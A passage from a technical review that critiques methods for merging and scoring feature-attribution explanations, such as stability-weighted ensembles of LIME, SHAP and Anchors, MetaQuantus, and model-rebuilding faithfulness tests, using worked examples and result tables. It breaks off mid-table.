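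The second test merged LIME, SHAP and Anchors on photographs of faces. The photographs had no expression labels, so Bobek and colleagues grouped the images by a neural network's output and used the group numbers as labels. To measure consistency, they trained more networks with different settings and built a separate classifier on each. They kept the number of groups the same, but the groups could differ, so the same label could stand for different expressions in two models. The correct attributions would then differ too, and an explainer that got both right would receive a lower consistency score.

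To measure stability, they used only changed copies for which "it was known that the explanation should remain unaltered". A change in the explanation counts as an error only under that condition, but they don't explain how anyone could know that it holds for a neural network.

Merging Anchors with the other two methods also averages scores that measure different things. Anchors looks for parts of the face that are enough to keep the prediction the same, but Bobek and colleagues take a score of 1 to mean that the prediction would have changed without that part. If a lender approves anyone with either a high income or large savings, "high income" is an anchor for an applicant who has both, even though removing the income would not change the decision. Anchors also never gives negative values, which Bobek and colleagues name as one reason why positive contributions dominate the merged maps.

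They report that in several cases the merged maps matched human intuition better than the individual explainers' maps did, probably because errors cancelled. But agreement with intuition indicates plausibility rather than correctness, and they published example images without measuring the agreement. They also say that the merged explanation is less likely than any single explainer to over- or underestimate a feature's importance. That may hold when the explainers are about equally good and make unrelated errors, but it fails in the example above, where B makes no errors and merging adds errors from A.

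The scores barely varied between images. Bobek and colleagues put this down to the large areas of each face with attributions near zero, which look alike in any two explanations. If an image has 100 regions, and two explanations each give five regions a 1 and the rest a 0, with no highlighted region in common, their differences add up to 10 and their similarity is 0.9. An explainer that highlighted completely different regions every time would therefore still score 0.9, and if it were combined with one explainer that scored a perfect 1, it would get 47% of the weight. On images like these the scheme is close to a plain average, which limits both its harm and its benefit. Bobek and colleagues suggest using a more sensitive similarity measure, but that would also increase a constant explainer's advantage over a correct one.

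Finally, they concede that a faulty model can also produce stable explanations, although they expect these to be less consistent. That expectation is reasonable, because a faulty model's explanations would differ from those of good models. But consistency offers no protection against a faulty explainer, which can repeat the same error on every model.

### What the loss area can and cannot repair

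In the tabular version, the loss area should count against explainer A. If the model relies mostly on the first feature, A's ranking puts the strongest perturbation on that feature, and accuracy drops.

Whether this is enough depends on how the scores are weighted. Suppose the third score is 1 minus the loss area, and all three scores have equal weight. A leads B by 0.117 on stability and 0.433 on consistency, or 0.55 in total, so B's loss area must be more than 0.55 smaller than A's for B to get the larger ensemble weight. This is practically impossible in a balanced two-class task. Accuracy starts at 1 or less and falls to about 0.5 when the model is guessing, so the loss area can hardly exceed 0.5.

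A user could put more weight on the loss area, but even giving it all the weight would not remove A's influence, because a weighted average only reduces the influence of a bad explainer. If B's area were 0 and A's were 0.5, their scores would be 1 and 0.5, and the merged attribution would be (0.67, 0.30, 0.33), with the ignored feature in second place. Using only the explainer with the smallest loss area would give B's attribution exactly. Bobek and colleagues mention selecting the best explainer as another use of their framework.

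With more sensible explainers, the loss area may hardly affect the weights. Mozolewski and colleagues computed it for a network that separates normal from abnormal heartbeats. In one of their tests on abnormal heartbeats, they perturbed the least important moments of each recording most strongly and got areas of 0.185 for LIME and 0.170 for SHAP. If the weights were based only on 1 minus these areas, LIME would get 49.5% of the weight and SHAP 50.5%.

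The ranking also depended on the settings. On normal heartbeats, LIME was slightly better than SHAP when the perturbation size was based on the recording (0.327 vs. 0.333). When it was based on a typical abnormal heartbeat, SHAP was clearly better (0.296 vs. 0.329). Mozolewski and colleagues preferred settings that separated the explainers more widely, but wider separation doesn't show that the ranking is correct.

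A subtler constant explainer could do well on all three scores. Accuracy is an average over many inputs, so if the same few features matter for most applicants, an explainer that always returned those features in the right order would have a small loss area. It would describe the model fairly well in general but be wrong about every applicant whose outcome depended on other features.

In later slides, *Demonstration of InXAI framework on ensemble classifier ML model*, the developers Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2022) recommend the loss area for comparing the performance of explainers, and stability for giving end users predictable explanations. In a lecture, *Evaluation approaches for XAI methods*, Bobek (2023) calls an explanation with low fidelity useless and asks whether high stability is always desirable. Discarding explainers that fail a faithfulness test, then using stability to choose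 among the rest, fits this advice better than a weighted sum, in which a high enough stability score can make up for low fidelity.

### Weighting models by the same scores

A companion paper applies the scores to models. Bobek, Mozolewski and Nalepa (2021), in *Explanation-driven model stacking*, average the predicted probabilities of several classifiers and let an optimiser look for weights that minimise

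$$\frac{(\text{loss area})^{a}}{(\text{stability})^{s}\,(\text{consistency})^{c}}$$

Here the loss area acts in the right direction, because a larger area increases the quantity to be minimised. Raising the exponent a, s or c puts more emphasis on the corresponding score.

This is a more natural use of self-consistency. With the explainer fixed (here, SHAP), differences in stability come mostly from the models, and a developer may well prefer a model whose behaviour changes smoothly.

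Their test used five classifiers on 200 points forming two interleaved half circles, with a third of the points held out. The table omits XGBoost and CatBoost, two kinds of boosted trees, because they got almost no weight in any run. It shows a random forest and two support vector machines (SVMs), one linear and one with a curved boundary.

| Emphasis | Forest / linear SVM / curved SVM | Accuracy | Loss area | Stability | Consistency |
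|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all exponents 1) | 0.36 / 0.27 / 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.060 | 0.872 | 0.895 |
| Loss area (a = 3) | 0.50 / 0.00 / 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.048 | 0.858 | 0.862 |
| Stability (s = 5) | 0.00 / 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.059 | 0.887 | 0.871 |
| Consistency (c = 5) | 0.29 / 0.35 / 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.067 | 0.876 | 0.902 |

Each run did best on the score it emphasised. The run with the best loss area had the lowest stability and the lowest consistency, while the most consistent run had the worst loss area. These results come from one small dataset with two features, and the loss area depends on the models as well as on the explanations. Still, one would want to see the opposite pattern before using self-consistency as a stand-in for faithfulness.

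(The stability figures are also a reason to doubt that InXAI computes the formula printed for tabular data. That formula cannot exceed ε, so an average of 0.887 would need neighbourhoods almost as wide as the half circles themselves, whose radius is 1 by default.)

The consistency scores depend partly on how the weight is spread over the models. Bobek and colleagues multiply each model's attribution by the model's weight before comparing it with the others, so spreading the weight over more models shrinks the attributions and the distances between them. Two models with attributions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a consistency of 0.59 if each has half the weight and 0.78 if each has a fifth, although they disagree equally in both cases.

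They attribute the last run's high consistency to the similar weights of the two SVMs, which agree well with each other. But the stability run used only those two models, with equal weights, and was less consistent. Dilution explains the numbers better, because the largest weight was 29% lower in the last run than in the stability run, and the distance implied by the consistency score was 27% lower.

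Bobek and colleagues' results don't quite support their argument that better explanations need not reduce accuracy because the averaged model preserves the quality of the models it combines. The linear SVM alone had an accuracy of 0.82, higher than any of the averaged models. The run that emphasised the loss area combined the forest (0.74) and the curved SVM (0.76) and was slightly less accurate than either, although it classified only one fewer of the 66 test points correctly than the forest. They acknowledge that their framework does not guarantee that the explanations are correct.

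Choosing a model by the stability of its explanations can mean rejecting one whose explanations are known to be correct. Jakubowski and colleagues trained five models to predict how many flights a jet engine had left before failure. One was an Explainable Boosting Machine, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so its contributions can be read directly without a separate explainer. Its typical error was 15.4 flights, compared with 14.8 to 15.1 for the others. Its exact contributions were less stable than SHAP's attributions for the other four models, which were opaque. Jakubowski and colleagues credit SHAP with better fidelity in their abstract, but they measured only stability and consistency and did not check whether the SHAP attributions were correct.

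## Other ways of combining explanations and what they gain

Averaging comes with a guarantee for any weights that sum to 1, as long as none is negative. Krogh and Vedelsby proved it in 1994 for models that make predictions, and Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, carry it over to attributions. If t is the correct attribution and φ_ens the weighted average of the explainers' attributions φ_k, then

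$$\|\phi_{\text{ens}} - t\|^2 = \sum_k w_k\,\|\phi_k - t\|^2 - \sum_k w_k\,\|\phi_k - \phi_{\text{ens}}\|^2$$

The first sum is the average of the explainers' squared errors, and the second is the explainers' spread around the merged attribution. The proof is the same one that separated bias from variance in reruns, with explainers in place of runs. Because the spread cannot be negative, the merged attribution's squared error is never larger than the explainers' average, and the improvement is greatest when the explainers disagree most.

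The merged explanation can still be worse than the best member. In the example of the constant explainer A and the correct explainer B, A's squared error is 2.09 and B's is 0. The self-consistency weights give an average error of 1.21 and a spread of 0.51, and subtracting the spread from the average gives a merged error of 0.70. Equal weights give a merged error of 0.52.

A merged explanation is more accurate than any of its members when their errors point in opposite directions. Suppose two explainers return (6, 6, −2) and (6, 6, −4) for the lender's applicant, whose correct contributions are (6, 4, −3). Each has a squared error of 5, while their average, (6, 6, −3), has an error of 4 because their errors on the missed payment cancel. The average still overstates the contribution of years in the job by 2, because both explainers do and no choice of weights can remove an error that all the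 members share.

None of the experiments below had a known correct attribution to compare with. The experimenters judged their merged explanations by stability or by a measure of faithfulness, and sometimes by the same criterion they had used to set the weights.

### Averaging for stability

Bhatt and colleagues prove that a merged explanation's average sensitivity is at most the weighted average of its members' sensitivities. They conclude that it is at most as sensitive as any member alone, which is too strong. If one explainer's output never changes and another's changes by 1, their equally weighted average can change by 0.5. Similarly, they bound the merged explanation's error by the members' average error and conclude that merging does better than using one explainer. That follows for an explainer picked at random but not for the best one.

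The weights are chosen to minimise an upper bound on the sensitivity. The minimum puts all the weight on the most stable explainer, so the method in effect selects one explainer rather than combining several. It would select a constant explainer whenever one was available.

Their other method, AVA (Aggregate Valuation of Antecedents), averages one explainer over several people. It finds the training cases z nearest to the input x, computes their Shapley values, and weights each by the inverse of its distance ρ from x:

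$$\phi_{\text{AVA}}(x) = \frac{\sum_z \phi(z)/\rho(x,z)}{\sum_z 1/\rho(x,z)}$$

AVA is intended to be like a doctor who draws on past patients. It lowered the average sensitivity of the Shapley values from 0.16 to 0.07 on income data and from 0.47 to 0.31 on intensive-care records. Max-sensitivity fell less, and it barely changed on a small iris flower dataset (1.20 to 1.18).

Those results concern only stability. Bhatt and colleagues measured the faithfulness of six ordinary explainers in the same paper but did not report it for AVA, which may be unfaithful. Suppose the lender's applicant has two neighbours at equal distance, neither with a missed payment, whose contributions are (6, 4, 0) and (6, 5, 0). AVA returns (6, 4.5, 0), which omits the missed payment that lowered the applicant's score by 3 points. Bhatt and colleagues prove that AVA's output is a Shapley value, but for a game averaged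 over the neighbours rather than for the applicant's own prediction.

### Whether weighting beats a plain average

Calculating ensemble scores takes a lot of computing. *NormEnsembleXAI* (Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek, 2024) tested whether they do better than a plain average, using photographs, twelve explainers and one network, ResNet-18. The paper's own method puts the explainers' attributions on a common scale, then takes the average, maximum or minimum for each pixel. Some versions first subtract each explainer's mean attribution, which shifts zero and can flip signs, while others only divide by the standard deviation.

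They compared this with the 2021 ensemble score, using stability and consistency as its criteria, and with a regression trained to predict hand-drawn outlines of the objects from the explanations. Lower is better in every column:

| Explanation | Faithfulness (pixel removal) | Local Lipschitz estimate | Similarity between explanations of different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the single explainers | 0.051 | 0.549 | 0.367 |
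| Weighted by ensemble score | 0.024 | 0.249 | 0.344 |
| Plain average, mean subtracted | 0.023 | 0.325 | 0.107 |
| Plain average, scaled only | 0.023 | 0.314 | 0.167 |
| Regression on outlines | 0.104 | 0.217 | 0.757 |

The ensemble score made the explanations more stable than a plain average did, as expected, because the weights depended partly on stability. It did not make them more faithful, and it took about 49 seconds per explanation instead of about 0.1. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues explain the similarity by noting that the weighted average is nearly a plain one when the explainers have similar scores.

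The regression had the best stability in the table and by far the worst faithfulness, about twice as bad as the average single explainer's. Its explanations tended to highlight the centre of the picture and fade towards the edges, so it had partly learned where photographers place their subjects. Its explanations were therefore partly constant across images, and it did well on stability for the same reason a fully constant explainer does.

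On every measure, at least one of the twelve explainers beat all the merged explanations, though not the same one each time. The case for merging is therefore that it does reasonably well on all the measures.

Pirie (2025), in *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI*, also weights explainers by stability but judges the result by infidelity, so the test is independent of the weights. His method, AGREE, changes the input along a path through real cases of the same class and compares the changes in the explanations with the changes in the inputs. The weighted average and the plain mean consistently had the best infidelity, ahead of the median and the most stable explainer alone, though he gives no figures. He reports that the two averages performed similarly when the stability scores were equal, which is expected because equal weights make the weighted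 average a plain mean. The most stable explainer's poor result suggests that stability is not a good guide to faithfulness, since using that explainer alone should otherwise have worked well.

### Weights optimised for a stated quality

Decker and colleagues choose the weights for each prediction by optimisation. Their method works for any quality score that is an average squared gap, including infidelity and a squared version of average sensitivity. The merged explanation's score is then a quadratic function of the weights, so a standard solver can find the best weights exactly for a given sample of input changes. Their three versions minimise sensitivity, infidelity or the sum of the two.

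The choice matters a great deal if one of the explainers is bad. Return to A and B, and suppose that blanking out a region lowers the output by exactly the amount B gives it. Weights set for sensitivity alone would all go to A, which never moves. Weights set for infidelity alone would all go to B. To minimise the sum, let w be A's weight. If infidelity blanks out one region at a time and sensitivity uses the two noisy copies from before, the quantity to minimise is

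$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2.09)\,w^2 + 0.055\,(1-w)^2$$

The minimum is at w = 0.07, compared with 0.58 under the ensemble score. A's perfect stability gives it little advantage here because B moved only slightly between copies and A's errors are large.

Decker and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, with seven explainers for each network. The table gives the infidelity (lower is better):

| Network | Best single explainer | Plain average | Weights for stability | Weights for both | Weights for infidelity |
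|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.678 | 2.514 | 2.390 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.956 | 2.729 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.483 | 0.467 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.407 | 0.339 | 0.335 |
| Swin | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.366 | 0.341 | 0.335 |

In the last column, the experimenters used infidelity both to set the weights and to evaluate the result. They set the weights with 50 random changes and evaluated the result with 200 new ones, which reduces the circularity. Faithfulness correlation also improved on DeiT, from 0.311 for the best single explainer to 0.372. On ResNet-18 with another set of explainers, the gains persisted when the test replaced pixels with zeros or the image's mean instead of blurring them. However, all of these tests measure how the output responds to altered images, so they could share a bias.

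A plain average was less faithful than the best single explainer on all five networks. An average with weights set for stability did slightly worse than the plain average on the three convolutional networks and better on the two transformers, DeiT and Swin.

The effect of the weights also depends on which explainers are combined. In that other ResNet-18 experiment, weights set for stability gave a better infidelity than the plain average (2.97 against 3.16, with pixels set to zero). They also did best when the experimenters removed the top tenth of the pixels, beating even the weights set for infidelity. Favouring stability helped on this removal test because the most stable explainer in the set, guided backpropagation, also happened to be the best single explainer on it.

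The optimal weights varied from image to image, often over almost the whole range from 0 to 1. The sensitivity formula holds the weights fixed while the input changes, so it leaves out any change in the explanation that would come from recomputing the weights for a neighbouring image. A user who computes new weights for every image could therefore get less stable explanations than the optimisation implies.

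### Merging ranks instead of amounts

Explainers use different scales, and one way around this is to keep only the order of the features. Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, merge LIME, SHAP and Anchors in this way:

1. Score each explainer on faithfulness, stability and complexity, using only its ranking of the features where possible.
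2. Turn the three scores into one weight with TOPSIS, a method from decision analysis. An explainer's weight is D⁻/(D⁺ + D⁻), where D⁺ is its distance from an imaginary explainer with the best score on every criterion and D⁻ its distance from one with the worst.
3. Give each feature the explainer's weight divided by the square of the feature's rank, add these up over the explainers, and sort.

TOPSIS accounts for the size of the gaps between explainers' scores, which limits A's influence. With the earlier stability scores of 1 and 0.883, and rank-based faithfulness scores of −0.82 for A and 1.00 for B, A gets a weight of only 0.06. The complexity score doesn't affect this example. It depends only on which ranks occur, so any two rankings of the same features without ties have the same complexity. Complexity differs only when there are ties, such as those Anchors creates by giving zero to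 every feature outside its rule.

Chatterjee and colleagues explained random forests on five tabular datasets, with at most ten cases from each. They used the same three criteria to set the weights and to judge the result. SHAP was the most stable explainer on all five datasets. On faithfulness, the merged explanation with TOPSIS weights came first on breast cancer data, tied for first on a Taiwanese credit dataset and tied for last on another credit dataset. They aimed only for merging to avoid the worst result on any criterion, and it mostly did, but there were too few cases to support a much stronger conclusion.

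Vascotto and colleagues, who proposed the medoid method for sampling near real data, also merge by rank. They object that averaging can hide a feature completely. If three explainers give it v, v and −2v, the mean is zero although each of them thinks it matters. (The median, which Bhatt and colleagues also consider, would be v.) Their rule instead averages the feature's ranks r and adds a penalty for conflicting signs:

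$$\text{position}_j = \frac{\sum_l w_{lj}\, r_{lj}}{\sum_l w_{lj}}\,(1 + 0.15\,n_j), \qquad w_{lj} = \frac{\sigma_l}{\sqrt{|\bar a_l|\,|a_{lj}|}}$$

Here a_lj is explainer l's attribution for feature j, ā_l and σ_l are the mean and standard deviation of its attributions, and n_j is the number of explainers that disagree on the sign. A feature in a low position is important.

The weights favour whichever explainer gives the feature the smallest attribution. Suppose two explainers have the same mean and standard deviation. One ranks a feature first with an attribution of 1, and the other ranks it fifth with 0.01. The second explainer gets ten times the weight, so the feature's average rank is 4.6 instead of the unweighted 3. A feature therefore ranks near the top only if all the explainers give it a large attribution. This is cautious, but it gives a poor rank to a feature that only one explainer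 correctly detects.

They then attach a trust label to each merged explanation. An input is "robust" if its own stability score and the score predicted from its neighbours both reach a threshold, such as 0.8. It is "uncertain" if only its own score does, and "non-robust" if its own score is below the threshold. Checking the neighbours helps catch explanations that look stable by chance in an unstable region.

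Whether an input is labelled robust depends heavily on the merging rule. At the same threshold, 7.5% of inputs in a white wine dataset were labelled robust with the rank rule and 56.5% with a plain average. In a mushroom dataset, 98.8% of inputs were labelled non-robust with the rank rule, although three different networks classified every mushroom correctly.

The evidence for the stability scores is again disagreement between three networks, which is neither a faithfulness measure nor ground truth. On home-equity loans, the networks disagreed on 44% of the inputs with low stability and 18% of the others. On the beans and cancer datasets, the two groups of inputs barely differed. At best, then, a lender can take a low score as a sign that the decision may depend on which network it happened to train.

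They also say that under any good stability measure, a merged explanation should never be more stable than its most stable member. Their own results fit this, as do most of those in *Beyond single-model XAI* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025), which averages over different types of model. But a merged explanation can be more stable than all its members, because changes in the explainers' outputs can cancel just as their errors can. On ResNet-18, Decker and colleagues' weights for stability reduced average sensitivity to 0.410, compared with 0.483 for the most stable single explainer.

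### When explainers disagree

Much of this work aims to solve the disagreement problem, in which several explainers give conflicting attributions for one prediction and the user doesn't know which to believe. Pirie cites a study of practitioners who often settled such conflicts by choosing the explainer they liked best or the most recent one. Merging the explanations hides the conflict, but whether it resolves the conflict depends on why the explainers disagreed.

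Averaging explanations is appropriate if they are noisy estimates of the same quantity. But some predictions have more than one correct attribution, and *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also makes this point. The lender in the earlier example approves anyone with a high income or large savings. For an applicant with both, the Shapley value gives each feature half the credit, while an explainer that looks for a smallest sufficient set of features may return income alone, (1, 0). Each is correct by its own definition, but their average, (0.75, 0.25), suggests that income mattered three times as much as savings, which is wrong by either definition. The error formula does not apply here because the explainers have no common t.

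In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026) ask when merging explanations works, assuming there is a common answer. They treat each of ten explainers as a voter that ranks patches of an image, and combine the rankings with four voting rules. Borda count gives a patch points for its place in each ranking, and reciprocal rank fusion does the same but favours the top places more strongly. Kemeny–Young chooses the ranking that conflicts least with the voters' pairwise preferences, and the Schulze method compares patches head-to-head.

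The theory behind these rules assumes that the voters err independently and that a ranking π becomes exponentially less likely the further it is from the correct one, π*:

$$P(\pi \mid \pi^*) \propto \exp\big(-\gamma\, d(\pi, \pi^*)\big)$$

Here d is the distance between rankings and γ controls how tightly they cluster. Xu and colleagues therefore merge only the top n explainers, with the smallest n for which the distances pass a statistical test of this pattern. They measured success by masking the 20 highest-ranked patches. These are the results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, where lower is better:

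| Method | Accuracy left, all ten explainers | Accuracy left, filtered | Predictions unchanged, all ten | Predictions unchanged, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.37 | – | 0.45 | – |
| Borda count | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Schulze | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Kemeny–Young | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

The best single explainer scored 0.34 on both measures, accuracy and unchanged predictions after masking. Xu and colleagues describe these measures as the size of the change after masking, but they treat low values as good, which makes sense only if the values are what remains after masking. Merging all ten explainers gave worse results than using the best one. Filtering the explainers before merging them improved the merged explanations' score on accuracy but not on unchanged predictions. On images of skin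 lesions, the filtered versions beat the best single explainer on both measures.

Filtering seems to help, at least by this measure of faithfulness, but it is less clear that the noise model explains why. Xu and colleagues don't say how they ranked the explainers to find the top n. If they used the masking scores, they selected the explainers and evaluated the result by the same criterion, and dropping the weakest explainers would probably have helped whether or not the noise model is correct.

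The test also has to measure distances from the merged ranking, because nobody knows the correct one. If most of the chosen explainers highlight edges whether or not the network uses them, their rankings would cluster around a wrong answer in the pattern required to pass the test.

In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues trained models on disjoint parts of the data so that their explanations would be more independent. This made no meaningful difference, and they conclude that independence matters little in practice. But separate training data only makes the models' errors more independent. An explainer that favours edges will do so on every model, and merging cannot remove that kind of error.

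## Tests of stability scores against faithfulness and known answers

Developers who weight explainers by stability assume that a more stable explanation is more likely to be right. An experimenter can test this assumption in three ways:

1. Measure the stability and the faithfulness of the same explanations, and calculate how strongly the two are correlated.
2. Explain a model with known correct attributions, and check whether the more stable attributions are also the more accurate ones.
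3. Damage the input, the model or the explanation, and check whether the stability score gets worse.

Tests against known answers give the clearest results, but such answers exist only for simple models or narrowly defined quantities. The earlier examples conflict. Repeatability was a good guide to accuracy for KernelSHAP, but the exact contributions of an Explainable Boosting Machine were less stable than SHAP's attributions for opaque models.

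The wave with a ripple, f(x) = sin x + 0.1 sin 10x, allows a small test of the same kind. Across the six noise levels in its earlier table, the rank correlation between max-sensitivity and infidelity is −0.14, where 1 would mean that more stable attributions were always more faithful. The correlation is weak because light smoothing makes the attribution more faithful and heavy smoothing makes it less faithful, and these effects roughly cancel.

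### MetaQuantus

Real networks have no known answers, so Hedström and colleagues test whether the scores themselves are reliable. Their framework, MetaQuantus, checks whether a score of explanation quality stays about the same after a change too small to alter the predicted class, and whether it gets worse after a change large enough to alter it.

They make these changes in two places. In the input test they add random noise to the pixels, for example up to 0.001 for a minor change and up to 1 for a damaging one. In the model test they multiply every weight by a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of, for example, 0.001 or 2. The overall mark is an average of four parts:

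$$\mathrm{MC} = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[\,p_{\text{minor}} + (1 - p_{\text{damage}}) + u_{\text{minor}} + u_{\text{damage}}\,\big]$$

Here p is the average p-value of a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the scores before and after the change and gives a low value if they differ systematically. The quantity u_minor is the share of explainers that keep their rank after a minor change, and u_damage is the share of explanations that score worse after damage.

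The table shows some of the results for ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-18 network and three gradient-based explainers, averaged over the input and model tests. The last row is a fake score that Hedström and colleagues built as a check. It returns the same numbers whatever happens to the input or the model.

| Score | Overall mark | Same ranking after a minor change | Worse score after damage |
|---|---|---|---|
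| Deletion curve (pixel flipping) | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Parameter randomisation | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Fake score that never changes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The marks of 0.61 and 0.62 are only 0.11 and 0.12 above the fake score's 0.50, but the practical maximum is below 1. Max-sensitivity relies on random copies of the input, so even if a minor change has no real effect, the p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected p_minor is then about 0.5, which limits the overall mark to about 0.875.

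Max-sensitivity does well on the first demand and badly on the second. In one of the two damage tests, its u_damage was only 0.023. The formula reverses the comparison for scores where lower is better, so max-sensitivity indicated less stable explanations after the damage in about 2% of cases and more stable ones in nearly all the others. Its score on the p-value part of the same test was still the maximum, 1.000, because that part counts a change in either direction as a success.

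The likely cause is a detail of the formula. The version of max-sensitivity in MetaQuantus divides the attribution's change by the length of the input:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x + \delta)\|}{\|x\|}$$

Adding heavy noise to an image increases ‖x‖. If 90% of the pixels are black (0) and 10% are white (1), adding uniform noise between 0 and 1 makes ‖x‖ about 2.3 times as large, so an attribution that changes twice as much would still get a better score.

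This explanation implies that the 0.023 comes from the input test, and a comparison with the local Lipschitz estimate supports that. Damaging the weights does not change x, so dividing by the length of x cannot affect a before-and-after comparison, and the two stability scores should react similarly. In one test they did, with u_damage at 0.446 for max-sensitivity and 0.431 for the Lipschitz estimate. In the other they differed widely, at 0.023 and 0.498. The same pattern appears on all three of the smaller image datasets that Hedström and colleagues used. Max-sensitivity therefore probably failed on noisy images and performed close to chance when the weights were damaged.

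It isn't obvious that a good score should get worse in these tests. Suppose the damage replaces the lender's weights, (2, 1, −3), with (−1, 2, 0.5). The gradient for the new formula is (−1, 2, 0.5), so the gradient's infidelity is zero both before and after the damage. A perfect measure of faithfulness would therefore not change, and its u_damage would be 0. Hedström and colleagues concede that they don't expect this part to reach 1 in practice, but the more basic problem is that an explanation of the damaged model can be just as accurate as an explanation of the original.

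### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

A cleaner experiment leaves the model and the data alone and damages the explanation. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, do this, and they also propose a new measure of faithfulness to compare stability with. If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, they argue, it should be possible to rebuild the model's predictions from it:

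1. Turn the explanation into one curve per feature, which gives the feature's effect at each of its values.
2. For a new case, read the effect of each feature off its curve and add the effects to the model's average output.
3. Compare the sums with the model's real outputs on held-out data.

In symbols, the rebuilt model is

$$g(x) = \bar f + \sum_j c_j(x_j)$$

where each curve c_j averages zero over the training data. The score is R², which is 1 if g reproduces the model perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average.

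Selbæk and Hammer tested four explainers, two of which produce curves directly. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows the average prediction when every case in the data gets the same value of one feature. Accumulated local effects (ALE) adds up the changes in output over narrow intervals of the feature. For SHAP and LIME, they sort the attributions into 20 bins by feature value and average each bin. Before binning, they multiply LIME's slopes by the feature's distance from its mean.

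For the lender's formula, correct contributions give three straight lines, and adding them up recovers every applicant's score, so R² is 1. An explainer that gives every applicant the contributions (2, 2, −2) produces flat lines. The formula rebuilt from those lines gives every applicant the average score, so R² is about 0. A constant explainer therefore fails this test despite its perfect max-sensitivity score.

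The experiments covered 13 real datasets, nine synthetic designs and four kinds of model (random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines), each with 20 random splits of the data. On the real datasets, SHAP had an average R² of 0.80, ALE 0.71, PDP 0.70 and LIME 0.54. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve, every explainer's R² dropped below zero, with SHAP's falling to −0.42.

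The ranking depends on the data. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when the features are independent, the sum of the PDP curves is the best possible approximation to the model by any sum of one-feature curves. SHAP was slightly worse than PDP on all five synthetic designs with independent features, by 0.005 on average. On the real datasets, where features depend on each other, SHAP was ahead on 12 of the 13, by 0.096 on average.

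This yardstick gives no credit for describing interactions. If f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ and the features are independent with a mean of zero, the correct Shapley value of each feature is x₁x₂/2. For any given x₁, these values average to zero over x₂, so the curves are flat and a correct explanation gets an R² of 0. Binning also averages out random errors, so an explainer could be erratic on individual cases and still score well.

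A control that used no explanations scored close to the explanation methods. Selbæk and Hammer put the model's own predictions through the same bins and let a regression rescale the curves. This control reached an R² of 0.781, compared with 0.823 for SHAP and about 0.805 for PDP and ALE under the same rescaling. They conclude that the control loses to every explanation method, but LIME scored lower than the control, at 0.762.

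### Almost no correlation with max-sensitivity

Selbæk and Hammer then computed five established scores for the same explanations and correlated each score with the explanations' R². They computed max-sensitivity from 20 slightly changed copies of each of 200 held-out cases. Sparseness and complexity both measure how much an explanation concentrates on a few features.

| Established score | Correlation over all results | Average correlation among the four explainers for one model |
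|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.628 | 0.452 |
| Infidelity | 0.120 | 0.433 |
| Max-sensitivity | −0.237 | 0.035 |
| Sparseness | 0.190 | 0.012 |
| Complexity | −0.090 | 0.003 |

The right-hand column is the relevant one for choosing an explainer because it compares explainers on the same model and data. Knowing which of the four explainers was most stable gave practically no information about which best described the model.

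The middle column mixes datasets and models, so the −0.237 for max-sensitivity may partly reflect differences in how smooth the models are. The direction of the relationship is also unclear, because Selbæk and Hammer don't say whether they reversed scores where lower is better. If they did, more stable explanations tended to be slightly less faithful. If they didn't, more stable explanations tended to be slightly more faithful. A correlation of 0.035 is negligible either way.

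The reported 95% interval for that figure is −0.001 to 0.071, but it was calculated as if the 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and split were independent. They come from only 13 datasets, so the real uncertainty is larger. The average could also be near zero because stability was a good guide on some datasets and a bad one on others.

### Damage that max-sensitivity detects

The damage experiment gave a very different result. Selbæk and Hammer progressively damaged the curves, either by adding random noise (measured in standard deviations of the curve's own values) or by shuffling the values along the curve. They then checked how often each score was better for the intact explanation than for the damaged one, which would be 0.5 by chance.

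| Score | Noise of 0.5 | Noise of 1 | Noise of 2 | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| R² of the rebuilt model | 0.932 | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.887 | 0.962 | 0.347 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.361 | 0.364 | 0.291 |
| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.333 | 0.338 | 0.283 |

Max-sensitivity picked the better explanation about 96% of the time, nearly as often as the two best faithfulness measures and far more often than infidelity. This is the strongest evidence for stability scores. The kind of damage involved helps explain its apparent conflict with a correlation of 0.035.

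Random noise and shuffling both make a smooth curve jagged. On a jagged curve, a small change in the input moves the attribution a long way, which is exactly what max-sensitivity measures. That would also explain why its success rate barely depended on the amount of damage, while those of the two best faithfulness measures rose with it. The lender's curve for income shows what would happen with other kinds of damage, if incomes from 1 to 5 are equally common:

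| Curve | Contributions at incomes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Largest step | R² for income |
|---|---|---|---|
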